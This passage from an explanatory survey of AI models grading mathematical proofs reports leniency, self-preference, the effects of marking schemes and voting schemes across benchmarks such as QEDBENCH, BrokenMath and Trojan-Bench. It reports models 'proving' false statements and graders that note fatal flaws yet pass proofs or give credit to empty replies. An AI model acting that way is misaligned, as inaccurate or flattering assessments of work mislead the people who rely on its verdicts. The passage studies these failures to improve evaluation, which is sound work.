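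The experts' average mark was 0.795, against 0.830 from GPT-5.2 Pro and 0.901 from Maverick. The paper's abstract gives higher figures for mean inflation (0.18 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.20 for DeepSeek-V3, 0.30 for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 Max and 0.36 for Maverick), but each is the grader's maximum in a single field. Qwen and Maverick reached theirs in combinatorics, where the proofs were also among the worst. Experts passed only 27.3% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's combinatorics proofs and 9.1% of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's. A grader that passes 75% of incorrect proofs will inflate the pass rate by at most 7.5 percentage points if a tenth of the proofs are incorrect, but by up to 45 points if six tenths are. So some of the extra inflation in combinatorics would have appeared even if the graders were no worse at combinatorics than at other fields.

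All seven graders date from late 2024 to late 2025, and newer models have replaced them. Some of the newer models are lenient too. On the damaged olympiad solutions that Ospanov and colleagues used, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 graded an average of 2.24 points out of 7 too high and Qwen3.5-27B an average of 1.73 points too high, although both had a reference solution and a marking scheme.

*Beyond Benchmarks* reports a more mixed picture from the 2026 USAMO. Three models marked one another's proofs and their own, and people then reviewed the marks. The table gives each model's score as a percentage of the available points:

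| Proofs by | After human review | Marked by Gemini 3.1 Pro | Marked by Claude Opus 4.6 | Marked by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2 | 95.2 | 95.8 | 95.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4 | 85.7 | 80.4 | 74.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0 | 66.1 | 58.9 | 47.0 |

GPT-5.4's marks are almost identical to the reviewed ones, so a model grader need not be lenient. The comparison somewhat overstates the graders' accuracy, because the reviewers started from the models' marks instead of marking the proofs afresh. The contest also has only six problems. Leniency can distort the gap between models without changing their ranking. A weaker model makes more mistakes for a lenient grader to overlook, so Gemini's grading reduced GPT-5.4's lead over Claude from 48 percentage points to 29.

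### Graders that find the flaw and pass the proof

A lenient grader may have missed the mistake, or it may have found it and given a high mark anyway. *QEDBENCH* examined runs in which graders could write an analysis as well as a mark. The analyses frequently described a serious flaw in a proof that the grader then passed or marked too generously. The paper concludes that the problem is partly one of *calibration*, meaning the match between what a grader finds and the mark it gives.

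One analysis problem asked for a function that belongs to the space $L^p$ but to no other space $L^q$. Roughly, the integral of its p-th power has to be finite, and the integral of every other power infinite. GPT-5.2 Pro gave the proof 0.5 even though it correctly noted that a proposed function fails for every q below p and that the solver's suggested repair doesn't help.

Other marks are harder to defend. Sometimes a solver produced no text, and its reply contained only the problem statement and an error message. The experts gave these replies 0, but GPT-5.2 Pro gave one of them 0.5 for "including the correct problem context and formatting". It also gave 0.25 to a proof of an unrelated theorem because the argument was coherent.

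These comments may be attempts to justify marks that the graders reached in some other way, because in the main experiment a grader had to give its mark first, with no other text, and explain it in a second call. But the same pattern appeared in the runs with written analyses, so the order of the two steps can't be the whole cause. The six-level scale can't be the whole cause either, because the most lenient graders were just as lenient when they had to choose between pass and fail.

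Human graders also often give generous partial credit. One expert gave 0.75 to a solution by Claude Sonnet 4.5 despite writing that it was wrong because it constructed something that appeared to be impossible. A comment on Gemini's solution to the same problem says that it should not count as a proof but deserves points because the problem is so hard. Neither solution passed. A grader who gives a failed proof 0.5 may simply be rewarding effort, but passing a proof with a known fatal flaw is a mistake on any scale.

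If a grader names the flaw in its analysis but still passes the proof, a program or a second prompt could read the analysis and fail the proof. If the grader never notices the flaw, changing the pass mark won't help it tell that proof from a correct one.

### Gaps that graders miss

Gaps are easy to overlook because every sentence on the page may be true. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* points out that even when a statement is false, everything after it can follow correctly, so nothing looks wrong. The experts' comments in *QEDBENCH* include examples of several common kinds of gap.

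A proof may treat a special case as the general one. One algorithms problem covered all graphs, including infinite ones, but Gemini 3.0 Pro assumed the graph was finite and used induction on the number of edges in a cut. The expert gave the proof 0.25. The o3 proof from the previous section that considered only linear functions has the same defect.

Model graders can also miss that a proof uses a fact without checking the conditions under which it holds. One graph theory problem was about the *dual* of a graph drawn in the plane without crossings. The dual has one vertex for each region of the drawing and one edge for each edge of the original. It is guaranteed to have as many regions as the original has vertices only if the original is connected. For example, two separate triangles have 6 vertices, 6 edges and 3 regions, counting the outside. Their dual has 3 vertices and 6 edges, so by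 Euler's formula it has 6 − 3 + 2 = 5 regions, not 6. All five solvers ignored this condition, and the experts gave each proof 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5, as a grader, gave one of the proofs 0.9 and called the construction "mathematically sound".

Circular arguments are hard to spot when they assume the conclusion in a different form. One number theory problem was meant to be solved without the prime number theorem, which says that there are about x/ln x primes up to x. The o3-deep-research proof didn't name the theorem but used an equivalent fact, that the n-th prime is about n ln n. The expert gave the proof 0.5.

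Another of o3-deep-research's proofs confused "for each case there is something that works" with "there is something that works for every case". It had to show that a single list of directions leads a walker through a whole network, however someone numbers the exits at each junction. The proof showed that a random list works with probability at least 1/2 for any given numbering, and concluded that some list works for all of them, which doesn't follow. If there were only two numberings and two lists, each list might work for a different numbering. A random list would then work half the time for either numbering, but neither list would work for both. The solver needed to show that a random list's probabilities of failure for each numbering add up to less than 1.

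Finally, a proof may explain the easy parts in detail but only assert the hard one, often with a word such as "clearly". Gemini's proof of a bound on how long a random walk takes to visit a whole grid depended on how quickly the walk's position becomes nearly independent of its starting point, but gave no reason for the rate it used. The expert asked why the rate held and gave the proof 0.75. In a combinatorics problem, o3-deep-research got 0 for a proof that made no progress for several paragraphs and then assumed the statement it was supposed to prove.

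Checking a proof line by line is a poor way to find most of these gaps, because the problem is something the proof leaves out. Asking where the proof uses each condition of the theorem works better. A grader who did this for the dual graph would have seen that the proof never uses connectedness and known that something was missing.

Some graders may also mistake dense notation for rigour. The marks given by Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick rose slightly with the density of mathematical typesetting commands in a proof, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.16. GPT-5.2 Pro showed no such effect. The researchers read this as bias, but the correlations are weak, each accounting for less than 3% of the variation in marks. They are also not adjusted for proof quality. If better proofs contain more formulae, a fair grader would show a similar correlation.

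### Proofs of false statements

A proof of a false statement must contain an error, so a grader that passes one is wrong. Models readily write such proofs. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) turned 2025 competition problems into 504 plausible but false statements. A model altered each problem after being given a correct solution, and an IMO medallist checked and refined the results. For example, the USAMO problem about a polynomial with a nonreal root became a request to prove that all its roots are real.

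GPT-5 offered a proof of the false statement 29.0% of the time, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so 70.2% of the time. Models did this more often when they could not solve the original problem. On problems that required a proof, GPT-5's rate was 21.5% when it had solved the original and 47.7% when it had not.

A newer test in *Beyond Benchmarks* uses false versions of results from recent research papers. GPT-5.5 claimed to prove about 28% of them, GPT-5.4 62% and Claude Opus 4.6 more than 95%. The figures can't be compared directly with GPT-5's because these statements are about research mathematics, but false proofs were still common in the spring of 2026.

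Both tests concern models that write proofs, but models that grade them are at similar risk, because their instructions present the statement as something to be proved. An algebra problem in *QEDBENCH* turned out to be false, and some solvers "proved" it by claiming that polynomials in two variables x and y form a *principal ideal domain*, a system in which every ideal consists of the multiples of a single element. This claim is wrong because the polynomials with no constant term form an ideal that contains both x and y, and only constants divide both, so no single member can generate it. The experts gave every solution to this problem 0 or 0.25, but nearly every model grader gave the proofs that made this claim 0.9.

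Another problem asked for a proof that a graph has a unique minimum spanning tree (a set of edges connecting all its vertices with the lowest total weight) exactly when two properties hold. This is also false, and at least one solver gave a counterexample. DeepSeek-V3 gave the solution 0.75, deducting marks because the solver had refuted the statement instead of proving it. The researchers treat this as a grader penalizing a solver for being right. But DeepSeek-V3 also missed a good reason to deduct marks. It accepted the solver's replacement claim, that the second property alone is equivalent to uniqueness. An expert who marked GPT-5 Pro's solution called the same claim wrong and gave that solution 0.25.

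### Do models favour their own proofs?

*Self-preference* is a model grader's tendency to overmark proofs by its own model or model family. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), a study of self-preference in general, measures it by comparing the marks a model gives its own answers with independent judgements of the same answers. The independent judgements are needed because if Gemini gives its own proofs higher marks than Claude's, Gemini's proofs may just be better.

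*QEDBENCH* uses a regression for the same purpose. In simplified notation, it models the mark that grader g gives to proof p as

$$m_{gp}=\alpha_g+\beta h_p+\gamma s_{gp}+u_p+\varepsilon_{gp}.$$

Here $\alpha_g$ is the grader's general severity, $h_p$ is the experts' mark, and $s_{gp}$ is 1 if the grader and the solver belong to the same family and 0 otherwise. $u_p$ allows for features of a proof that affect all graders alike, and $\varepsilon_{gp}$ is random error. The coefficient γ estimates how much a grader raises its marks for proofs from its own family, after accounting for the quality of the proof and the grader's usual severity.

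The estimated bias towards a grader's own model family was +0.033 for Gemini, −0.002 for Claude, −0.009 for GPT and −0.014 for DeepSeek. The researchers call these effects negligible, and even Gemini's is less than a quarter of a point on a 7-point scale. The results are evidence against graders favouring their own family, but they provide little evidence about how a model grades its own proofs. Only one of the seven graders in the main experiment, Gemini 3.0 Pro, was also a solver, and Gemini was the only family with a positive estimate. The other families had different models in the two roles, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 as solver and Claude Opus 4.5 as grader.

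Studies of other tasks have found clearer preferences. *Play Favorites* (2025) also controlled for quality and found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, and that GPT and Claude graders favoured answers from their own model families. Two older Claude models showed almost no preference for their own answers, and Llama 3 8B marked its own down. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites later work by Pombal and colleagues that found same-family preference even when graders had a marking scheme. None of this work was specifically about proofs, and style preferences may matter more on tasks with no correct answer.

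General leniency, rather than self-preference, explains most of the overmarking of the USAMO proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each overmarked their own proofs by 11 or 12 percentage points, but Gemini overmarked Claude's by 19. Claude's proofs had lost 53.0 points and Gemini's 25.6, which left more room to overmark Claude's, so the share of lost marks each grader restored is a better comparison. Claude restored 22% of the marks lost by its own proofs and 23% of those lost by Gemini's, so it showed no favouritism on this measure. Gemini restored 44% for its own proofs and 36% for Claude's, a small difference for a contest of six problems.

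A model could also overmark its own proofs without favoring them, because it accepts the same false lemma when grading that it used when solving. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) studied tasks with answers that a program can check. Models preferred their own incorrect answers mainly on questions they were bad at solving, and long reasoning before the verdict reduced the effect. If the same holds for proofs, self-preference should be worst on hard problems, where the marks are also hardest to check. Using a grader from another model family is a simple precaution, but it won't help with errors that both families make.

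### Invented errors

Some graders reject correct steps or demand details that an expert reader would not need. DeepSeek-V3 failed 12.3% of the correct proofs in *QEDBENCH*, the highest rate of the seven graders. In complex analysis, its marks averaged 0.14 below the experts', and those of xAI's Grok 4 averaged 0.15 below. *QEDBENCH* reports that the models penalised proofs for leaving out steps in standard integrals, while the experts accepted the omissions. Few of the problems were in complex analysis, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

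How harshly a model grades depends on the set-up as well as the model, so a single figure for its harshness or leniency can be misleading. Ospanov and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-27B with its extended reasoning switched off. On a 7-point scale, its marks were 3.40 points too low when it saw only the problem and the proof, but 1.54 points too high when it also had a reference solution and a marking scheme.

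Telling a grader to be strict can make its marks less accurate. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (Sapkota and Murshed, 2026) found that, on an undergraduate discrete mathematics exam, a strict prompt sometimes led models to deduct marks harshly and miss valid partial reasoning. A more generous prompt reduced the average error for every model family tested, including ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and Alshiekh, 2026) found that a short "strict grader" instruction made the marks of 14 out of 17 open models unusable on a computer vision exam, where the answers were not proofs. A generous prompt suits an exam, in which most answers deserve some credit, but is risky for deciding whether a theorem has been proved.

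Experts invent errors too. One algebra proof in *QEDBENCH* concerned a map φ that preserves addition and multiplication and sends 1 to 1. The proof used the step φ(q) = qφ(1) = q for every rational number q. The expert called this a "deep logical flaw" that assumed its own conclusion, and gave the proof 0.5, partly because of it. But the step is correct. If q = m/n, the sum of n copies of φ(q) is φ(m), which is mφ(1), so φ(q) = qφ(1). Perhaps the proof should have included this line, but omitting it doesn't make the proof circular. A model grader that correctly accepted the step would have looked less accurate when compared with the expert.

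### How much a pass is worth

A pass is less reliable when few of the proofs are correct, as the example of DeepSeek-V4-Flash in the previous section showed. Suppose a grader marks 2,000 proofs, passing 95% of the correct ones and 20% of the incorrect ones. If half are correct, it passes 950 correct proofs and 200 incorrect ones, so 83% of the proofs it passes are correct. If only one in twenty is correct, the grader, with the same error rates, passes 95 correct proofs and 380 incorrect ones, so only 20% of the proofs it passes are correct.

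In general, if a share q of the proofs is correct, and the grader passes a share a of the correct proofs and b of the incorrect ones, the probability that a passed proof is correct is

$$\frac{aq}{aq+b(1-q)}.$$

The same calculation for the three graders in the first table gives:

| Grader | Passes that are right, with 67.7% of proofs correct | Passes that are right, with 5% correct |
|---|---|---|
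| GPT-5.2 Pro | 83% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82% | 10% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 73% | 6% |

On the original mix of proofs, Maverick doesn't look much worse than the others, and a user who spot-checked its passes would find most of them sound. When only 5% of the proofs are correct, nearly all of each grader's passes are wrong. The second column is probably optimistic, because it assumes the graders' error rates stay the same. If few proofs are correct, the problems are usually hard for the solver, and so are likely to be hard for the grader too.

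When correct proofs are rare, reducing false acceptances helps far more than reducing false rejections. If one proof in twenty is correct, only 21% of the proofs passed by the grader in the example would be correct, even if it passed every correct proof instead of 95% of them. To raise that 21% to 95% while still passing 95% of correct proofs, the grader could accept no more than about one in 380 incorrect proofs, instead of one in five.

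## What reference solutions and marking schemes add

Many of the model graders described so far were given a reference solution, a marking scheme, or both, which nobody could provide for a new theorem. Their results therefore depend partly on these aids, which don't always make the marks more accurate.

### What each aid lets a grader do

Ospanov and colleagues give an example that shows how the aids differ. The first problem of the 2025 USAMO asks for a proof that, for any positive integers k and d, and for every large enough odd n, all the digits of $n^k$ in base 2n are greater than d. The reference solution shows that each of the last k digits is greater than d, and includes the remark that there are no other digits because $n^k<(2n)^k$. A flawed version without the remark is otherwise almost identical and earns 6 out of 7.

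A grader that sees only the problem and the flawed proof has to notice that something is missing and decide whether it matters. It could reasonably think the missing remark too obvious to need saying. With the reference solution, the grader can find the omission by comparing the two texts, but still has to guess how many points to deduct. The marking scheme settles the deduction, because its last point requires a proof that $n^k$ has at most k digits. A scheme's items also describe the steps of a correct proof, so a grader that has the scheme may gain little from the reference solution.

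### Four conditions on the same proofs

Ma and colleagues tested all four combinations on the proofs in ProofBench. The table gives each grader's mean absolute error, in points out of 7:

| Grader | Problem alone | With reference | With scheme | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
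| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

Used alone, the reference solution reduced every grader's error by 4% to 21%, and the marking scheme reduced it by 36% to 54%. For every grader except o3, the scheme alone gave a smaller error than both aids together. Some of these differences are too small to mean much, but they have a consistent cause. Adding the reference solution to the scheme raised all six graders' marks, by 0.3 to 0.8 points on average. This helped o3, whose marks had been 0.38 points too low, but Gemini's marks went from 0.15 points too high to 0.63 points too high. Perhaps graders use the reference solution to fill gaps in the proof.

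Reference solutions and marking schemes help most with partial credit. Without them, o3's marks averaged 1.7 points too high on proofs that experts had given 0 to 2. It also gave proofs worth 5 to 7 about 0.8 points less than it did with both aids. Ma and colleagues infer that a grader without these aids struggles to judge how much progress a proof has made.

The test favours the scheme, though, because the experts had used the same one. The grader could see which steps the experts had rewarded, and so could match their marks more closely without judging the mathematics any better. Ma and colleagues also gave o3 a different scheme, either regenerated with the same model and prompt or written by another model. In both cases o3's marks moved further from the experts', even though the experts had not followed their scheme rigidly.

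### Trojan-Bench

To build Trojan-Bench, Ospanov and colleagues chose a target mark at random for each USAMO solution, then planted errors that should reduce the solution to that mark under MathArena's marking scheme. Other benchmarks collect proofs first and then have experts mark them. The 48 solutions contain 71 planted errors, including 27 logical gaps, 18 misapplied theorems and 12 conceptual errors. Two annotators marked the solutions separately, then settled their differences to give each one a final mark.

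Twenty graders took part, counting a model with and without extended reasoning as two. Fourteen marked the solutions both with the two aids and *blind*, with only the problem and the solution. The table gives results for nine of those fourteen, averaged over repeated attempts. A positive bias means the marks were too high.

| Grader | QWK, blind | QWK, with aids | Bias, blind | Bias, with aids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
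| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.40 | 0.63 | −1.41 | −0.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.34 | 0.57 | −0.03 | +0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 0.44 | 0.56 | −0.60 | +0.96 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.37 | 0.47 | +1.57 | +1.37 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.46 | 0.42 | −0.14 | +1.46 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.37 | 0.28 | −1.00 | +1.94 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.45 | 0.29 | −0.15 | +1.90 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.18 | 0.08 | +1.04 | +2.91 |
| GPT-4o | 0.04 | 0.06 | +0.80 | +3.06 |

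Across the 14 graders, the aids did not bring the marks any closer to the annotators'. The mean absolute error, based on each grader's most frequent mark for each solution, was 1.99 points with the aids and 2.00 without. The average correlation rose from 0.39 to 0.50, so the graders ranked the solutions better, but they also became too generous, with their average bias going from −0.51 to +1.48.

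Ospanov and colleagues single out three smaller models, GPT-5 Mini, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-8B, as agreeing better with the annotators when grading blind. GPT-5 Mini is a weak example, because its QWK differed between the two settings by less than it typically varied between attempts, and its correlation was higher with the aids. The effect is clearer for Kimi K2.5 and for Qwen3.5-27B, which they don't single out.

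### A broken proof that earned five points

The researchers print six cases in which one of these three models gave a bad solution a much higher mark with the aids. In one, GPT-5 Mini graded a damaged solution to the sixth problem, in which cupcakes stand in a circle and each of n people gives every cupcake a score. Each person could cut the circle into n groups of neighbouring cupcakes, each worth at least 1 in total to that person. Contestants have to prove that the cupcakes can be shared out so that everyone's share is worth at least 1 to them.

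The reference approach cuts the circle into groups that suit one person, then connects each person to every group worth at least 1 to them. By Hall's theorem, everyone can have a different group that they are connected to if every set of people is collectively connected to at least as many groups as there are people in the set. If this condition fails, the proof reduces the problem to a smaller one.

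The damaged solution connects people to single cupcakes worth at least 1, instead of to groups. Suppose there are two people and four cupcakes, and both people give every cupcake a score of 1/2. Each person could cut the circle into two pairs worth 1 each, but no single cupcake is worth 1 to anyone. No person is connected to any cupcake, so Hall's theorem doesn't give a matching. The annotators gave the solution 0.

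When blind, GPT-5 Mini called the definition of the connections the main fatal flaw and noted that the rest of the argument relied on it. Its average mark over 16 attempts was 0.75. With the aids, it went through the scheme item by item:

1. For defining the graph of connections, it gave no points, because the definition was wrong.
2. For Hall's theorem, it gave partial credit. It wrote that the solution invoked the theorem correctly but relied on the wrong graph.
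3. For reducing the problem, it again gave partial credit, because the idea was essentially right even though it depended on the same mistake.

The average mark was now 5.62. GPT-5 Mini found the flaw in both settings, but with the scheme it stopped treating the flaw as invalidating the later steps. Ospanov and colleagues explain that a scheme divides one judgement about the whole proof into several smaller ones. A broken proof that uses the right theorem contains the phrases the grader expects from the scheme, and a small model tends to start from full marks for an item and deduct a little.

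In another case, GPT-5 Mini seemed to miss the flaw once it had the aids. The annotators had given the solution 1 point. When grading blind, the model wrote that an inequality was "asserted without clear derivation". With the aids, it described the argument containing this inequality as "clear and valid" and gave the solution 7 points in every attempt.

These cases show the largest differences for each model, so they don't show how common the problem is. The problem also occurs in larger models, although Ospanov and colleagues write that it doesn't. In their own results, Gemini 3 Pro Preview gave an average score of 5.25 to a solution of the cupcake problem that was worth 0. It penalized the faulty definition, then gave full credit for the two later items. Ma and colleagues report that o3 similarly sometimes rewarded proofs that followed the structure of the marking scheme even when their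 central claims were false.

### Why the two benchmarks disagree

The aids made graders less lenient on ProofBench but usually more lenient on Trojan-Bench. Differences between the models tested can't fully explain this, because GPT-5's bias fell from +1.03 to +0.30 on ProofBench but rose from −0.60 to +0.96 on Trojan-Bench. Ospanov and colleagues also tested the small model Qwen3.5-9B on both sets, with its extended reasoning switched off. The aids raised its QWK from 0.47 to 0.70 on ProofBench, but its QWK on Trojan-Bench was close to zero with or without them.

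The proofs probably account for much of the difference. A Trojan-Bench solution is a correct solution altered to be wrong, so it matches the reference and the scheme almost everywhere, and the grader has to focus on the few places where it differs. Most model-written proofs are not copies of the reference, so ProofBench is the better guide to ordinary use. Trojan-Bench shows the risk when a proof closely imitates a correct solution, intentionally or not.

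The design of the marking scheme may matter too. The example scheme from Trojan-Bench is a list of items with points for each, the kind of scheme that Chen criticizes for olympiads. ProofBench schemes can also cap the total score. For the USAMO problem about a polynomial with a nonreal root, a proof with a flawed final lemma can earn at most 5 points. A similar cap for a wrong definition might have prevented the high marks for the cupcake solution.

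Training can also reduce the overmarking. Ospanov and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 plant errors in the same way to produce 200 more solutions, and trained Qwen3.5-9B on them. With the aids, its bias on Trojan-Bench fell from +3.23 to +0.27, and its QWK rose from 0.02 to 0.35. Some of the training examples were solutions to the same six problems. Without these, the bias still fell to +0.17, but the QWK reached only 0.23.

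### Correct proofs that differ from the reference

A reference solution shows one way to prove a theorem, but a correct proof may use another. This can lead a grader to reject valid work, as when ProofAutoGrader gave 0 to the original geometry proof that a human gave 6. A marking scheme can allow for small variations. For example, the ProofBench scheme for the polynomial problem gives full credit for proving the final lemma with either Rolle's theorem or Descartes' rule of signs. But it doesn't cover proofs that never need the lemma.

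*Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues, 2026) describes RefGrader's method and uses it to mark olympiad proofs written by small models. The method groups the known solutions to a problem by approach, matches each new proof with one group, and marks it from 0 to 7 on a scheme written for that group. This is close to the olympiad practice of keeping a separate list of items for each approach. The paper describes the method as validated against human marks, but the method still depends on somebody having found the approach before. A proof that took a new approach would have to go into the nearest group, whose scheme might not suit it. At an olympiad, such a script would go to the problem captain.

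Researchers can also tell the grader how closely to follow the marking scheme. Ma and colleagues gave three graders a reference solution and a marking scheme, then compared a flexible instruction, which allowed equal credit for valid alternatives, with a strict one, which penalized departures from the scheme. Mean error was lower with the flexible instruction for o3 (0.96 against 1.10), but lower with the strict one for Gemini 2.5 Pro (1.23 against 1.34) and o4-mini (1.27 against 1.37).

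The researchers conclude that weaker graders need more rigid guidance, but the strict instruction lowered all three graders' marks by 0.3 to 0.4 points on average, which would help any grader that was too lenient. It also made all three worse at ranking each problem's proofs as the experts did. The smaller average error is therefore not evidence that Gemini and o4-mini treated unusual proofs more fairly, and they may have treated them less fairly.

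Prompts can also be inconsistent about how much freedom the grader has. A grading prompt in *QED-Nano* (2026), a paper about training a small model to write proofs, ranks mathematical validity above the marking scheme and calls the scheme "advisory", but also says the grader must follow the scheme when assigning points. The grader can't follow both instructions if a valid proof earns nothing under the scheme.

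### Faulty schemes and references

Experts take a long time to write a good scheme, so researchers often have a model do it. About 22 of the 145 schemes Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote for ProofBench fell short of the experts' standard. A bad scheme could shift the marks of every proof of its problem in the same direction, so averaging wouldn't remove the error. Even sensible schemes can differ in how much partial credit they give, as ProofBench's and traditional olympiad schemes do, and marks from two such schemes aren't comparable even if both graders read the proof perfectly.

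A mistake in the reference solution could do more harm, because graders are told to trust it. ProofAutoGrader's prompt tells the model to assume that the reference is correct. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* uses a prompt that requires the model to accept only the reference's final answer when a problem has one. If that answer is wrong, every correct solution will fail, and a solution with the same mistake may pass. A marking scheme based on the faulty reference would repeat the error, so it would not be an independent check.

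There is little direct evidence of how often references are wrong or whether graders notice. The risk depends partly on where the solutions come from. Ma and colleagues used official solutions where they could and third-party websites where they couldn't. Mahdavi and colleagues took the reference solutions for their training problems from discussion threads on the website Art of Problem Solving. The false statements among the *QEDBENCH* problems show that even experts can set something impossible to prove. One easy precaution is to recheck the reference whenever several strong solvers agree on a different answer.

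### When nobody knows a solution

Writing a good marking scheme is also difficult without a reference solution, and Ospanov and colleagues call this an open problem. The grader still has the exact statement, a general description of what counts as a proof, and any published results the proof cites. It can check whether the proof uses every condition of the theorem and test doubtful claims on small cases.

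Ospanov and colleagues suggest that a grader could first outline the proof it expects, then compare the submitted proof with that outline. This may work for problems the grader can solve, but if it can't solve the problem, its outline may be wrong.

Blind results are the best available guide to grading without a known solution, but an imperfect one. Much of the accuracy that graders lose without the aids is in partial credit, which matters little for a new theorem, where the proof either works or doesn't. These tests also use olympiad problems, some of which the grader can solve unaided, giving it a reference solution of its own. It is much less likely to have one for a research problem that nobody has solved before.

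## Combining several gradings and selecting the best proof

When a single grading is unreliable, researchers can grade each proof several times and combine the results. They can call one model repeatedly, since its verdict varies from call to call, or use several models. They can then average the marks or take a vote on pass/fail verdicts. Under *majority*, a proof passes if more than half of the graders pass it, and under *unanimity*, only if all of them do.

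### What voting can gain

Suppose three graders each pass a share p of some group of proofs, independently of one another. Unanimity then passes p³ of the group, and majority passes p³ + 3p²(1 − p). The table applies this to the example grader from earlier, which passes 95% of correct proofs and 20% of incorrect ones:

| | One grader | Majority of three | Unanimity of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct proofs passed | 95% | 99% | 86% |
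| Incorrect proofs passed | 20% | 10% | 0.8% |
| Passes that are right, if 5% of proofs are correct | 20% | 33% | 85% |

A majority vote improves on a single grader in both respects. Requiring a unanimous vote rejects more correct proofs, but it makes a pass far more trustworthy when correct proofs are rare.

These gains depend on the graders making different mistakes. If all three passed the same 20% of incorrect proofs, requiring unanimity would still let 20% through. If instead 10% of incorrect proofs contain an error that no grader can detect, and each grader independently passes one in nine of the rest, each grader still passes 20% overall. All three then pass 10.1% of incorrect proofs, compared with 0.8% if their mistakes were fully independent. With 5% of proofs correct, only 31% of the proofs accepted unanimously would be correct. Adding more graders of the same kind could not bring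 false acceptances below 10%, and each one would reject a few more correct proofs.

Averages have the same limit. If each mark has an error with standard deviation σ, and the errors of any two graders have correlation ρ, the error in the average of k marks has standard deviation

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}}.$$

If the standard deviation σ of a single grader's error is 2 points, averaging three graders with independent errors reduces it to 1.15 points. If the correlation ρ between graders' errors is 0.5, averaging three reduces it only to 1.63 points, and adding more graders can't bring it below 1.41.

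### Three cheap graders on 1,000 proofs

Grayzel tested voting on IMO-GradingBench with three *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. The table shows their *precision*, the share of passed proofs that experts also passed, and their *recall*, the share of expert-passed proofs that the grader passed:

| Grader or rule | Precision | Recall | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
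| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 81.5% | 81.2% | 87.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71.6% | 88.9% | 84.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 64.0% | 95.3% | 80.1% |
| Majority | 74.4% | 91.2% | 86.3% |
| Unanimity | 85.5% | 77.7% | 87.9% |

Unanimity gave higher precision and majority voting gave higher recall, but neither clearly beat DeepSeek in overall agreement. Before checking 600 proofs that had played no part in designing the test, Grayzel predicted that unanimity would win outright, but it only tied with the other combinations. The trade-off appeared again there and on ProofBench, where unanimity had 88.7% precision and 58.5% recall, against 78.6% and 81.9% for majority. The ranking of the single models reversed on ProofBench, with Gemma going from worst to best. How a voting rule will affect precision and recall on new proofs is therefore easier to predict than which model will grade them best.

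The graders also tended to pass the same incorrect proofs. Of the 659 proofs that experts failed, DeepSeek passed about 63, GPT-OSS 120 and Gemma 183. If their errors were independent, all three would have passed about 3 of the same proofs, but they passed 45.

Part of the excess comes from the four-level scale the models used. Experts gave 32 of the 45 proofs a 4 or 5, which the models had to round up to a pass or down to almost nothing. The other 13 are still about four times the number expected if the graders were independent. Some of the experts' marks may also be wrong. GPT-5.5 regraded 25 of the 45 proofs without seeing earlier marks and agreed with the three graders on 10.

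A lenient grader adds little to a unanimous panel because it rarely objects when the others don't. Removing Gemma changed the verdict on just one of the 1,000 proofs. Repeating a single model can be nearly as useful as adding another. On a sample of 200 proofs, GPT-OSS agreed with the experts 85.1% of the time on average, but 88.8% when a proof had to pass three separate runs. Requiring repeated passes removes those caused by random variation between runs, but not errors the model makes every time.

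### What a grading costs

At May 2026 prices, one grading cost Grayzel $0.0016 with GPT-OSS, $0.035 with Gemini 3.1 Pro at its default setting and $0.162 with Claude Opus 4.7. On a sample of 200 proofs, two cheap models, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek, matched the frontier models at roughly 1 to 10% of the cost. "Matched" here means that the data rule out a disadvantage of more than five percentage points. The panel of three cost $1.73 for all 200 proofs, against $32.45 for Opus. More reasoning quadrupled Gemini's cost without improving its agreement with the experts.

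These graders all had a reference solution. Grayzel notes that *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* found that without a reference solution, cheap graders were about 10% less accurate than frontier ones. The saving may therefore not carry over to new theorems, where a wrong verdict also matters more.

### Rejecting a proof after any objection

In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) have one model check a proof several times and reject it if any check finds an error, a method they call pessimistic verification. They argue that a model often misses a subtle error, so a majority vote discards the few checks that catch it. If the model catches an error in 30% of checks, five checks have an 83% chance of catching it at least once but only a 16% chance of catching it three or more times, so a majority vote of five is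 worse than a single check. In their tests on IMO-GradingBench, adding checks made almost no difference to majority voting but kept improving pessimistic verification.

False alarms accumulate too. If one objection is enough to reject a proof, a model that wrongly objects to a correct proof 5% of the time will reject it 23% of the time over five independent readings.

The best of the three versions tested is *progressive*. It checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds an error. Each check of a part focuses on that part but includes the rest of the proof as context. An obviously bad proof therefore takes one call, and a proof that passes all three rounds takes at most seven. With GPT-5-mini, this raised the share of incorrect proofs rejected from about 66% to 82%, but lowered the share of correct proofs passed from 92% to 85%. Only proofs with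 full marks counted as correct.

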